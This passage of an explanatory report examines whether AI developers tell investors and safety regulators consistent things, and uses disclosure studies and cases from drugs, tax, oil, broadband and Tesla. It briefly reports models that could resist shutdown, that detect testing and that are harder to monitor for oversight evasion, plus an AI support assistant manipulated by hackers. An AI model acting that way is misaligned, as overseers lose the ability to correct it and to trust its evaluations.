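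The 2% figure for social system harms has the opposite weakness, because it depends on fine distinctions between risk types. For example, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers doesn't count as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. Merging the 24 types into seven broad groups raises the share of social system harms that companies warned about from 2% to 42%, and accepting a warning about any AI harm raises it to 67%. Each time, companies still warned about a smaller share of social system harms than of system failures, so that ranking is much more reliable than the 2% figure.

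Two studies can interpret the same sentence differently. In its February 2025 report, Alphabet wrote that its AI tools could negatively affect "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns". Allmendinger and colleagues coded this as disclosing harm to employment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the same catalogue of risks, and their hand-read sample included Alphabet's filing for the same year, but they reported no disclosure of people losing work to AI. Both readings are defensible when a company mentions a risk only as one word in a list.

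The study's main weakness for judging frontier developers is that it excludes private companies, because the matching requires SEC filings. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranked high among the excluded companies. Another weakness is that the databases rely on press coverage, which favours large companies that journalists already follow.

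### What companies change after an incident

Companies seldom revised a warning in response to an incident. In 45% of covered incidents they left the relevant text unchanged, and in another 44% they changed it without adding anything about the type of harm. In their filings, companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

Companies mostly seem to have started warning about AI in response to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, not to accidents of their own. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company disclosed a type of risk for the first time. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, and more than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. A new warning is therefore weak evidence that a company has had an accident or discovered anything about its own systems.

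Even a warning that appears soon after an incident may have another cause. In August 2023 Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted an unintelligible image to users by itself. Snap had named no AI harm in its February annual report, but in its October quarterly report it warned that its AI products might "fail to perform as intended". By then British regulators had issued a preliminary enforcement notice over My AI, and Snap mentioned the notice in the same paragraph as the warning. The regulators are at least as likely as the glitch to have prompted the warning.

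Meta's case is closer to describing a known event as a future risk. Starting on 17 April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to give them access to Instagram accounts. In January, Meta had told shareholders that its AI work "may introduce" additional vulnerabilities. On 30 April, it wrote that the work had introduced them and added a reference to the users of AI agents, but it did not mention the hack. Meta might not have known about the hack yet, since the database gives the date it began, not the date Meta discovered it.

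### What general-purpose developers acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* covered sustainability reports, AI principles and governance documents as well as securities filings. The 539 documents came from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model searched them for the same 24 risk types, and human reviewers checked every decision about whether a company had acknowledged a risk.

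Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. On average, these 13 acknowledged 8.1 of the 24 risks, compared with 2.9 for all 100 companies. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100 acknowledged that competition between developers might lead them to release unsafe systems.

A comparison of company filings with a survey of 272 specialists showed no correlation between how severe the specialists rated a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. Companies have standard language for discrimination because it has led to lawsuits and regulation for years, while few have faced costs from a misaligned model.

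The study has a serious weakness as evidence about frontier developers. It leaves out model cards, the per-model reports in which a company such as Google is most likely to discuss misalignment. Its sample dates from December 2025, before SpaceX and Anthropic were listed. The sample has only 13 developers, so adding one would also change the percentages. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that models could resist shutdown, so including it would have raised the figure for misalignment from 2 in 13 to 3 in 14.

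### Can a language model measure concern?

These studies measure what companies wrote, which may not be what they were worried about. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested whether texts reflect their writers' concerns, using responses to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation in 2020 and 2021. They used 348 responses in which the same organisation or person had written a free text and answered survey questions about their concerns.

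A language model scored each text five times, from 0 to 5, for concern about safety, rights and whether AI decisions can be explained. The scores were almost identical each time, but they barely matched the survey answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even for rights, the model's scores accounted for about 3% of the variation in the survey answers.

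The 38 business associations sounded considerably more worried in their texts than in their survey answers, while the 15 public authorities sounded less worried. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't claim that the business associations stressed danger to look responsible, because differences in expertise or in the conventions of such texts could also explain the result.

Part of the mismatch comes from a difference in the questions. The researchers asked the model whether a text discussed safety risks, while the Commission's survey asked respondents how concerned they were. Someone can write at length about a risk that worries them only slightly. The study also used only one model and one consultation, and survey answers are an imperfect measure of belief.

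The result doesn't undermine the counts in the other studies, because of how they were made. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted keywords and read sentences by hand. The other two teams gave language models the easier task of deciding whether a passage names a kind of harm, and compared the answers with human ones. But the result does mean that the counts can't be used, as they commonly are, to infer which harms developers worry about more. If 85% of large developers acknowledge discrimination and 15% acknowledge misalignment, they don't necessarily worry more about discrimination.

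### What silence means

A company must tell investors about a danger only if it is material to them, a standard called financial materiality. Impact materiality covers harm to other people, even if it never costs the company anything. European sustainability reporting rules require both, an approach called double materiality.

The evidence supports relying on the investor standard alone only where somebody can make the company pay for harm. Supporters of that standard argue that it is enough because harm to others eventually reaches shareholders through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Companies disclosed the risk types of a substantial minority of privacy incidents, where a person whose data leaks can complain or sue. They missed all 65 incidents involving a decline in the quality of public information, over which no particular person can sue. Fraud falls in between on liability, because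 in most incidents someone else had misused the system, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Companies missed 42% of the fraud incidents.

A company's size also affects whether it has to warn shareholders about a risk. Suppose a change to an AI search engine costs publishers $500 million, and there is a 1% chance that the company will have to compensate them. The company's expected cost is $5 million, which is 10% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 million a year, but about 0.001% for Alphabet. The smaller company would probably have to warn its shareholders and Alphabet would not, though the publishers lose the same amount in both cases. This could explain why Amazon had warned of the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents. In one of the other incidents, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and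 24 workers went to hospital, but Amazon named no AI harm in its annual reports before or after.

When a large company's securities filing does not mention a harm, a reader can usually infer only that the company did not expect it to cost shareholders much. Even that inference is uncertain, because the company may have overlooked the danger, relied on a general warning about defective products, or left out something it should have reported. Allmendinger and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they had no data on what each incident cost. They do not treat a missed incident as a breach of the law.

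If a company like Anthropic reported no AI harms in its filings, that would be stronger evidence that none of its models had seriously failed than the same omission by a company that earns most of its revenue elsewhere. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue depends on its models, so a serious failure of one of them would almost certainly matter to its shareholders. Its filings could still omit harms that affect many people slightly.

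### Has anyone compared the two sets of documents?

No study appears to have systematically compared what a developer tells investors with its safety filings about the same models. Most research covers only one or the other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, grades developers' safety frameworks, including how openly they report risks, while the studies of annual reports cover only securities filings. *Unmitigated?* comes closest, but it pools each company's documents, so a developer that discussed misalignment in its AI policy but not in its annual report would count as having acknowledged it.

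A few developers now publish both prospectuses and system cards, so researchers could do a paired study, coding each developer's two documents from the same months against the same 24 risk types. They would also need to know how much such documents differ when nobody has a reason to mislead. The business associations in the European consultation sounded more worried in one half of a response than in the other, although both halves went to the same regulator.

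## How can a contradiction be told from a difference of purpose?

Investors and safety regulators ask different questions, so even an honest company will give them different accounts. Readers should check whether both statements could be true before treating a mismatch as a sign of deception.

### Five conditions for a contradiction

Two statements conflict only if they concern the same system, date, outcome, safeguards and standard of proof. Each invented pair below differs in one of these respects.

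| Condition | Told to one audience | Told to another | Why both can be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same system | "Our AI will run whole companies" | "Our AI cannot manage a week-long project" | One describes a future model, the other today's |
| Same date | "It cannot finish a day-long task" (March) | "It finishes most day-long tasks" (September) | The developer improved the model in between |
| Same outcome | "At worst, a failure would shut down a power grid" | "On average, a failure costs a customer an hour" | One is the worst case, the other the expected case |
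| Same safeguards | "The model can write working attack code" | "Customers cannot get attack code from it" | One is inherent risk, the other residual risk |
| Same standard of proof | "It could help someone build a weapon" | "It is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon" | A 1% chance makes both true |

Developers often blur the line between their current and future models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* argues that major developers, in much of their marketing, ask people to imagine how capable the models will become. Investors may therefore be paying for a future model while a regulator assesses the current one.

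Dates matter even within a single document. OpenAI (2026) revised its system card for Astra after releasing the model. On 22 September it noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and a week later it added an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra. Anyone checking a launch-day claim against the card needs the version OpenAI published that day.

People can change the outcome a forecast refers to when they repeat it. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He included severe misuse and the destabilising of society as well as threats to humanity's existence. Nolan's article on the prospectus described his estimates as the chance that AI destroys humanity, a much narrower outcome.

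Some of the most striking mismatches arise because one statement takes safeguards into account and the other doesn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical". Shortly before the release, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The first statement is about what Astra can do, and the second is about what OpenAI expects people to be able to do with it with those safeguards in place.

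Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Opus 4.8, on skills such as writing exploits. But when Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, they pass it to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model on those tasks. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that its new model is much better at hacking than Opus 4.8 or about the same, depending on which version it is describing.

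A company whose statements to investors and regulators don't match can easily claim afterwards that one statement assumed working safeguards. Readers should accept that explanation only if the company stated the assumption at the time.

A statement that something "could" happen is almost impossible to contradict, because any probability above zero makes it true. OpenAI at first did not rule out that Astra was "Critical", and later said that it was. The later statement needed stronger evidence but did not contradict the earlier one.

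Anthropic's best-known pair of statements, the warning of "existential risks" and the "low" rating, meets only one of the five conditions, that of the same outcome. The founder of the shopping app Nate allegedly exaggerated to investors how many purchases its AI completed. If he had also given a regulator the true figure for the same months, the two statements would have met all five.

Two statements can mislead even if they don't contradict each other. If a company tells investors only about residual risk and regulators only about inherent risk, each audience gets an incomplete account. The five conditions can show that a company has not contradicted itself, but they can't show that it has told each audience enough.

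### One sentence, two meanings

A company can also tell both audiences the same thing and leave them with different beliefs. Some words have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call it "glosslighting" when someone uses such a word to suggest the everyday meaning but can claim to have meant the technical one if challenged.

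"Reasoning" is one of their examples. In one well-known paper, it meant that a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper left open whether the model was "actually" reasoning, but its title stated without qualification that the method "elicits reasoning". The meaning of "agent" also varies. To most people it suggests someone who acts independently and can be held responsible, but technically it can mean a program that repeatedly generates text, uses software tools and stores the results until it reaches a stopping point. Companies also define the word differently, according to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025).

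If a developer writes "our agents reason" in both a pitch deck and a safety filing, investors may picture a digital employee while the regulator pictures a program that generates text in a loop. Anyone comparing the two documents would find that they agree, because the wording is the same. This kind of ambiguity therefore hides mismatches, which is the opposite of the error that comes from ignoring the five conditions, where the reader finds mismatches that don't exist.

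Using a word that has both an everyday and a technical meaning is weak evidence of dishonesty. LaCroix and colleagues do not require an intention to deceive, only that the misunderstanding was foreseeable and that companies benefit from it. They mostly treat the everyday meaning as an exaggeration, but the technical meaning can mislead too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were programs running in a loop, but a regulator who had read only that description would have underestimated them.

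"AGI" is harder to define because its technical meanings also conflict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used six approaches to defining AGI to judge the claim that current AI systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but three other approaches did not. Another required evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the last rejected yes-or-no answers. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise doesn't settle whether Astra qualifies. But it shows that two people can agree on what a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

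Experts disagree in this way. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need.

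OpenAI used this flexibility when it launched Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (report quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Days earlier, Sam Altman had reportedly called the term "an irrelevant marketing term" at best (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

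Investors could take Brockman's words as news of a historic product, but nobody could prove them false, because he gave no definition or test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). The same vagueness is also useful for addressing audiences worried about danger. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that it lets people present AGI as either the ultimate solution to the world's problems or a threat to humanity's existence.

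Before comparing two statements, readers should replace any vague terms with the company's own definition or test for them. If the company has given neither, there is no claim to compare.

### How much a mismatch proves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of developers materially misstate something to one of their audiences. Someone compares one pair of statements from each of 100 developers and finds mismatches for 60% of those that misstate and 30% of the honest ones. The results are as follows.

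| | Mismatch | No mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that misstate | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest developers, simple comparison | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Honest developers, after checking the five conditions | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The simple comparison produces 36 mismatches, 12 of them from developers that misstate. A mismatch therefore raises the probability of misstatement from 20% to 33%:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.33

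Two out of three accusations would be wrong. If checking the five conditions cuts the rate of mismatches among honest developers from 30% to 5%, only 16 mismatches remain. Of these, 12 are real contradictions, so the probability that an accusation is correct rises to 75%.

Removing false alarms helps more than catching more misstatements. If the simple comparison caught every developer that made a misstatement but still flagged 30% of the honest ones, a flagged developer would have only a 45% chance of having made one.

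Finding no mismatch is only weak evidence that a developer has made no misstatement. In the simple comparison, it lowers the probability of a misstatement from 20% to 12.5%, because 8 of the 64 developers without a mismatch still misstate. A developer can make the same false claim to both audiences, such as that its safeguards work, or use a word that each audience understands differently.

These results depend on assumed rates, and nobody knows the true ones. If only 5% of developers misstate, a mismatch that survives the five conditions means a 39% chance of misstatement, not 75%. If readers applied the conditions too generously and explained away a third of the real mismatches, the 75% would fall to 67%.

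Comparing more statements also raises the chance of finding a false mismatch. If each pair of statements from an honest developer has a 5% chance of producing one, and the pairs are independent, a critic who checks ten pairs has a 40% chance of finding at least one. Someone who searches hundreds of pages and publishes only the worst example has shown very little, so critics should say how many pairs they checked.

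### Deciding which account to believe

Even a real contradiction shows only that at least one statement is false, not which one. Suppose a developer tells investors that its model completes week-long projects alone, and tells a regulator that the same model, on the same date, needs help with most tasks longer than a day. The developer may have given false information to the investors, the regulator, or both.

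People usually believe a statement more if it hurts the person making it. That doesn't help here, because the developer told each audience what that audience wanted to hear. It does help when a company gives an audience unwelcome news. For instance, Fried reported that OpenAI acknowledged at the Astra launch that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that the company called the decline serious.

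*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that panic about AI can feed the companies' hype, so an admission that looks harmful can also be good publicity. A dramatic warning about humanity's future is more likely to work this way than OpenAI's admission, which gave customers a specific reason to worry about the product they were buying. Specific, unglamorous admissions therefore deserve more trust than dramatic warnings.

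The account that carries the heavier legal penalty for being false is often more reliable, because someone has probably checked it. The law rarely punishes a company for warning too much, however, so a heavy penalty makes a reassurance more believable but a warning only slightly more so. The penalty also matters little if regulators never check what they receive.

An account based on test data is usually better than one based on a general impression. In the example, records of how often people had to step in would probably settle the matter. But companies can choose which test to cite. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a multi-step workflow. A developer could accurately report the first number to investors and the second to a regulator.

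Safety tests are also limited because models may detect that they are being tested. Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in a draft of its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times. On this point, the prospectus may be a better guide than a good test score, even though it is further from the data.

A company's actions can reveal more than its statements. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX's AI business by 2029. Few companies would commit this much unless they expected enormous demand, so the contracts support Anthropic's claims about how useful its models will be.

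A company's spending commitments can show what it expects if humanity survives, but they reveal little about how likely it thinks survival is. A company that feared AI but thought its rivals would build it anyway might sign the same contracts as one that didn't. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A bill due in 2036 wouldn't matter in that case either, because nobody would be left to collect it.

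Spending on safety looks like a more direct test. Anthropic said about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, Hindustan Times reported, but the draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. The 6% is hard to judge, though it may seem low for a company that warns of catastrophe, because it covers only one week, some safety work needs skilled people more than computers, and the company decides what counts as safety.

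Staffing has similar weaknesses as evidence. If the developer in the example employs hundreds of people to correct the model's work, its claim to investors is probably false. But a company can move people between "safety" and "product" teams without changing what they do. thezvi put Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300, but that total doesn't show how many employees work on safety. Headcounts will also become less informative as models take over more of the research.

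An insurer is an outsider with money at stake, so if it examines a developer's records and then charges a very high premium, that is a reason to doubt the developer's reassurances. A lack of insurance is harder to interpret. Insurers may refuse to cover an AI catastrophe because they have no past claims on which to base a price. A developer also has little reason to insure against damage far greater than everything it owns, even if it thinks the damage is likely, because it would go bankrupt before paying for most of it.

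## Has comparing accounts exposed misstatements in other industries?

Other industries have compared companies' accounts for much longer than the AI industry has, with mixed results.

| Industry | What was compared | Who compared it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Confidential refusal letters and companies' press releases | Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Companies had passed on 14% of the FDA's criticisms |
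| Tax | Profit reported to shareholders and to the tax authority | Tax auditors and researchers | Larger gaps went with larger audit adjustments |
| Oil | Exxon's published carbon cost and the costs in its project plans | New York's attorney general | Exxon won in 2019 |
| Broadband | Providers' warnings to their regulator and remarks to investors | Campaigners and the regulator | The regulator reached different conclusions in 2015, 2017 and 2024 |
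| Cars | Tesla's advertising and what its cars could do | California's vehicle regulator | Tesla changed its advertising, then sued |

### Drug companies' press releases

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems it found. Until 2025 the public could usually read this letter only if the FDA later approved the drug, so shareholders had to rely on the company's account of it.

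Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, and five colleagues could read both the agency's letters about new drugs and the companies' press releases. They split 61 letters, sent between August 2008 and June 2013, into 687 separate criticisms. They counted a criticism as matched if the company's press release covered the same issue, even in less detail, according to Pink Sheet (2015). Gaffney (2015) reported the results in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*.

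| What the FDA told the company | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All criticisms | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Criticisms about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Criticisms about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The 14% figure may make the companies look worse than they were. The average letter contained about 11 criticisms, and a press release is much shorter. A company that reported the two most serious of 11 criticisms would score only 18%, although its shareholders might know most of what mattered.

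The last two rows are harder to excuse. In 13 of the 32 cases where the FDA had asked for a new trial, the company didn't mention the request, although a new trial can delay a drug by years and almost any investor would want to know about it. The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) reports that companies issued no press release after 11 of the 61 refusal letters, and that another 13 press releases included none of the FDA's criticisms. So for 24 of the 61 refusals, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a company press release.

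Lurie's team found incomplete accounts, which are not necessarily illegal, since American investors generally can't sue over a pure omission. The researchers also worked for the FDA, which had proposed in 2010 to publish the letters, over the industry's objection that this would unlawfully reveal commercial secrets. But although the FDA may have judged some drugs wrongly, there was no doubt about what it had told the companies, so the researchers didn't have to decide which of two company accounts to believe.

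Companies were even less open about refusals at an earlier step, when the FDA declines to review an application because of serious deficiencies. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for them.

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in one public database. All concerned drugs it had later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). On 4 September (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*) it made a bigger change, releasing 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also said it would publish new letters promptly after sending them. The FDA removes trade secrets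 from the letters but leaves in the companies' names. One of its stated aims is to make companies give investors complete information.

An investor can now check a press release against the letter, so a company has less reason to leave out a request for a new trial. Repeating Lurie's study with letters sent since September 2025 would show whether press releases have improved.

### Two profit figures

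American companies report one profit to shareholders and another to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They usually want the first to look high and the second low. But even an honest company will report two different figures, because accounting standards and tax law have different rules.

Corporations with at least $10 million in assets generally have to explain the gap to the IRS on Schedule M-3. This form is a reconciliation statement, in which a company explains the differences between two accounts it has given of the same thing. It separates temporary differences, which reverse in later years, from permanent ones. A simplified version for an invented company, in millions of dollars, might look like this.

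| Item | Reported to shareholders | Temporary difference | Permanent difference | Reported to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales minus ordinary costs | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Interest on city bonds | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Cost of a new machine | −1 | −9 | 0 | −10 |
| Government fine | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Profit | 10 | −9 | 1 | 2 |

A company can report a profit of $10 million to shareholders and $2 million to the IRS, and both figures can be correct. If it buys a $10 million machine that should last ten years, its accounts for shareholders spread the cost over those years, while tax law may let it deduct the full cost in the first year. The two figures also differ if the company earns interest that is exempt from federal tax or pays a fine that it can't deduct.

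An auditor who saw only the two totals would see an unexplained $8 million gap. The form shows that the machine accounts for most of it, so the auditor can ask for the invoice. A company that had invented a $9 million deduction would have to enter it somewhere on the form and might struggle to explain it.

Lillian Mills, an accounting researcher, tested whether a gap between the profit a company reports to shareholders and its taxable profit is a useful warning. Preliminary results in *Corporate Tax Compliance and Financial Reporting* (Mills, 1996) showed that the more shareholder profit exceeded taxable profit, the more the IRS adjusted the company's tax return after an audit. *Book-tax differences and internal revenue service adjustments* (Mills, 1998) again found that larger gaps went with larger proposed adjustments.

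A proposed adjustment does not prove that a return was false, because the company can contest it. Part of the relationship could also arise because auditors look harder at companies with large gaps and so find more to adjust, even if those companies are no less honest than others. Mills's findings therefore support treating a large gap as a reason to question a company, but not as proof that it cheated.

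After several profitable corporations had attracted attention for reporting little or no taxable income, *Bridging the reporting gap* (Mills and Plesko, 2003) proposed a more informative reconciliation of book and taxable income. The existing form, Schedule M-1, had only ten lines, so a company could combine very different items in one number. The IRS introduced Schedule M-3 for tax years ending on or after 31 December 2004.

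The new form also gave researchers inside the IRS better data. *Use of Assets in Large and Mid-Size Corporations* (Contos, Guyton and colleagues) used it to study how the gap between the returns that manufacturers reported to shareholders and to the IRS varied with their ownership, debt and foreign activity. Tax returns are confidential, so outsiders who want to make this comparison for individual companies have to estimate taxable profit from the notes to the public accounts.

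The form shows the IRS both the profit a company reports to shareholders and the profit it reports for tax, so a company that exaggerates to shareholders gives the IRS a reason to ask questions. Shareholders see only the profit reported to them, so the form brings only the IRS closer to being the shared audience in Farrell and Gibbons's theory.

### Exxon's two carbon costs

New York's attorney general sued Exxon for fraud over a gap between two of the company's figures. The state had investigated for about three and a half years and obtained millions of pages of documents, but it lost the case.

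The first figure, which Exxon called its proxy cost of carbon, represented all the climate policies that governments might adopt. Exxon used it to forecast world demand for oil and gas. The published values for developed countries approached $60 per ton of emissions by 2030 and $80 by 2040.

The second, the greenhouse gas cost, was what a particular project might have to pay under local rules. Exxon gave its business units unpublished default values and told planners to replace them if they had better local information. The Canadian province of Alberta, for example, charged for only a percentage of emissions, so planners there used lower costs than the defaults.

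New York argued that investors had every reason to think the two costs were interchangeable, according to White & Case's *Trial Concludes in Exxon New York Climate Change Investor Fraud Case* (2019). If New York was right, Exxon had told investors it was planning for a high cost while using a lower one.

Suppose an oil project emits 1 million tons a year, and local law charges $20 a ton on a tenth of that. The project would pay $2 million a year. At the proxy cost of $80 a ton for all its emissions, it would pay $80 million, so New York would count the $78 million difference as missing costs. Exxon would answer that it had already used the $80 to lower its forecast of demand, and with it the oil price and project revenue it expected, and that the $2 million was what the project itself would be charged.

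In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, Judge Ostrager (2019) accepted this explanation and found that the two costs measured different things. New York had conceded this before the first witness testified. Exxon had also disclosed by 2014 that it used both costs. In a report to shareholders that year, it wrote that its businesses must include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate" when requesting project funding.

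He also found that the difference wasn't material. In his view, no reasonable investor would have bought or sold shares because of speculative costs 20 or 30 years away on unidentified projects. New York had said it would call investors who claimed to have been misled, but it called none. The state laws it used didn't require proof of intent or of reliance on the statements, so a fraud claim requiring that proof would have been even harder to win.

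New York's experts didn't help its case. One put the proxy cost into 27 of Exxon's project models, but at least 19 of those were not models for making investment decisions. The projects also still returned an average of 12.7% after his changes. Another expert pointed to falls in Exxon's share price after news of official investigations. The only clearly significant fall followed a report that California was investigating whether Exxon had lied about the risks of climate change. The judge noted that investigations are bad news for a company even if it has done nothing wrong.

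Some evidence did suggest that people could confuse the costs. Rex Tillerson, then Exxon's chief executive, told shareholders in 2016 that the carbon price in Exxon's forecast went "into all of our economic models" for investment decisions. Rodger Reed, an analyst at Wells Fargo, wrote that Exxon applied its proxy cost to all future developments, and he apparently thought Exxon counted that cost as a project expense. The judge considered Tillerson's remark consistent with his testimony and thought Reed's misunderstanding should not have changed Reed's view of the shares.

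The court therefore decided that the difference was legitimate and unimportant to investors, but Exxon may still have explained it poorly. The judge conceded that the passage containing "where appropriate" could perhaps have been in bold type. If Exxon had published a short table showing where each cost entered its calculations, it might have prevented Reed's mistake and answered New York's main allegation before the trial.

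### Internet providers and investment

Internet providers gave their regulator a gloomier account of new rules than some of them gave investors. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering net neutrality rules, which stop providers from blocking or slowing lawful content. It could base them on Title II, a part of communications law written for telephone companies. Large providers warned the FCC that this would reduce investment in their networks. But that December, Verizon's finance chief told investors that the possibility of Title II rules did not influence how the company invested.

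The FCC's *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015) chose Title II. It cited the Verizon remark as a sign that large providers would keep investing, despite what they had suggested in their comments to the commission.

Two years later a new majority on the commission proposed to undo the decision, relying heavily on spending totals. The FCC's fact sheet, *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2017), stated that broadband investment had fallen two years in a row, for the first time outside a recession in the internet era. But the campaign group Free Press had just published *It's Working* (2017), which found that publicly traded providers had invested 5% more in the two years after the 2015 vote than in the two years before. The report drew on providers' financial disclosures, their statements to investors and their construction of new networks.

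Both figures could be right, even for the same companies. Suppose providers invested $60 billion and $70 billion in the two years before the vote, and $69 billion and $68 billion in the two years after. Investment fell in each year after the vote, but the two-year total rose about 5%, from $130 billion to $137 billion.

Neither figure shows how the rules affected investment, because that would require knowing how much providers would have invested without them. The providers' two accounts didn't necessarily conflict. A company could honestly warn the FCC that strict rules would make it invest less than it otherwise would, while assuring shareholders that it would keep investing. Verizon's finance chief, however, denied that the rules influenced investment at all. He was speaking for one company, and the rules might have affected other providers more.

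The commission repealed the Title II classification in December 2017. Free Press asked for it to be restored, arguing that the 2015 decision had been promoting investment as intended (Free Press, 2023). The commission restored the rules in April 2024 and was not persuaded that they would hold back investment. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025 because of the wording of the law, so it did not settle the argument about investment.

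The FCC had providers' statements to both investors and regulators throughout, but it had no figure defined the same way in both, such as a provider's planned spending for the next three years with and without the rules. An investor remark was therefore good evidence against a sweeping claim that Title II would stop investment, but poor evidence about whether it would reduce investment by 5%.

### Tesla's driver assistance

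Tesla described its driving software much more modestly to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) than its chief executive, Elon Musk, did to investors. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla's lawyers classed the software as driver assistance, which needs constant human supervision, and said they expected the finished version of its city driving feature to remain in that class. In January 2021, Musk told investors he was highly confident that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year.

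Tesla stood to benefit from each description. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to obtain a permit and report collisions, and Tesla avoided those duties for software it classed as driver assistance. Investors would pay more for a company that was about to sell self-driving cars. The lawyers and Musk might have had different versions of the software in mind, but both were making predictions about roughly the same period. The public learned of the letters because PlainSite, a legal transparency group, obtained them through a public records request.

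The California DMV based its case on Tesla's advertising, not on Musk's forecast. From May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In November 2023, the DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers, because the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still can't, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

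Tesla argued in its defense that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long to object. It also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The first argument has some merit as a complaint about fairness, but the delay doesn't make an advertisement any clearer to a customer.

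An administrative law judge sided with the DMV after a five-day hearing in July 2025. The judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). This resembles glosslighting, since an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot to supervise it, but many car buyers would expect a system with that name to need less supervision.

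The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing before the deadline, and the DMV announced on 17 February 2026 that it would not suspend either licence (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

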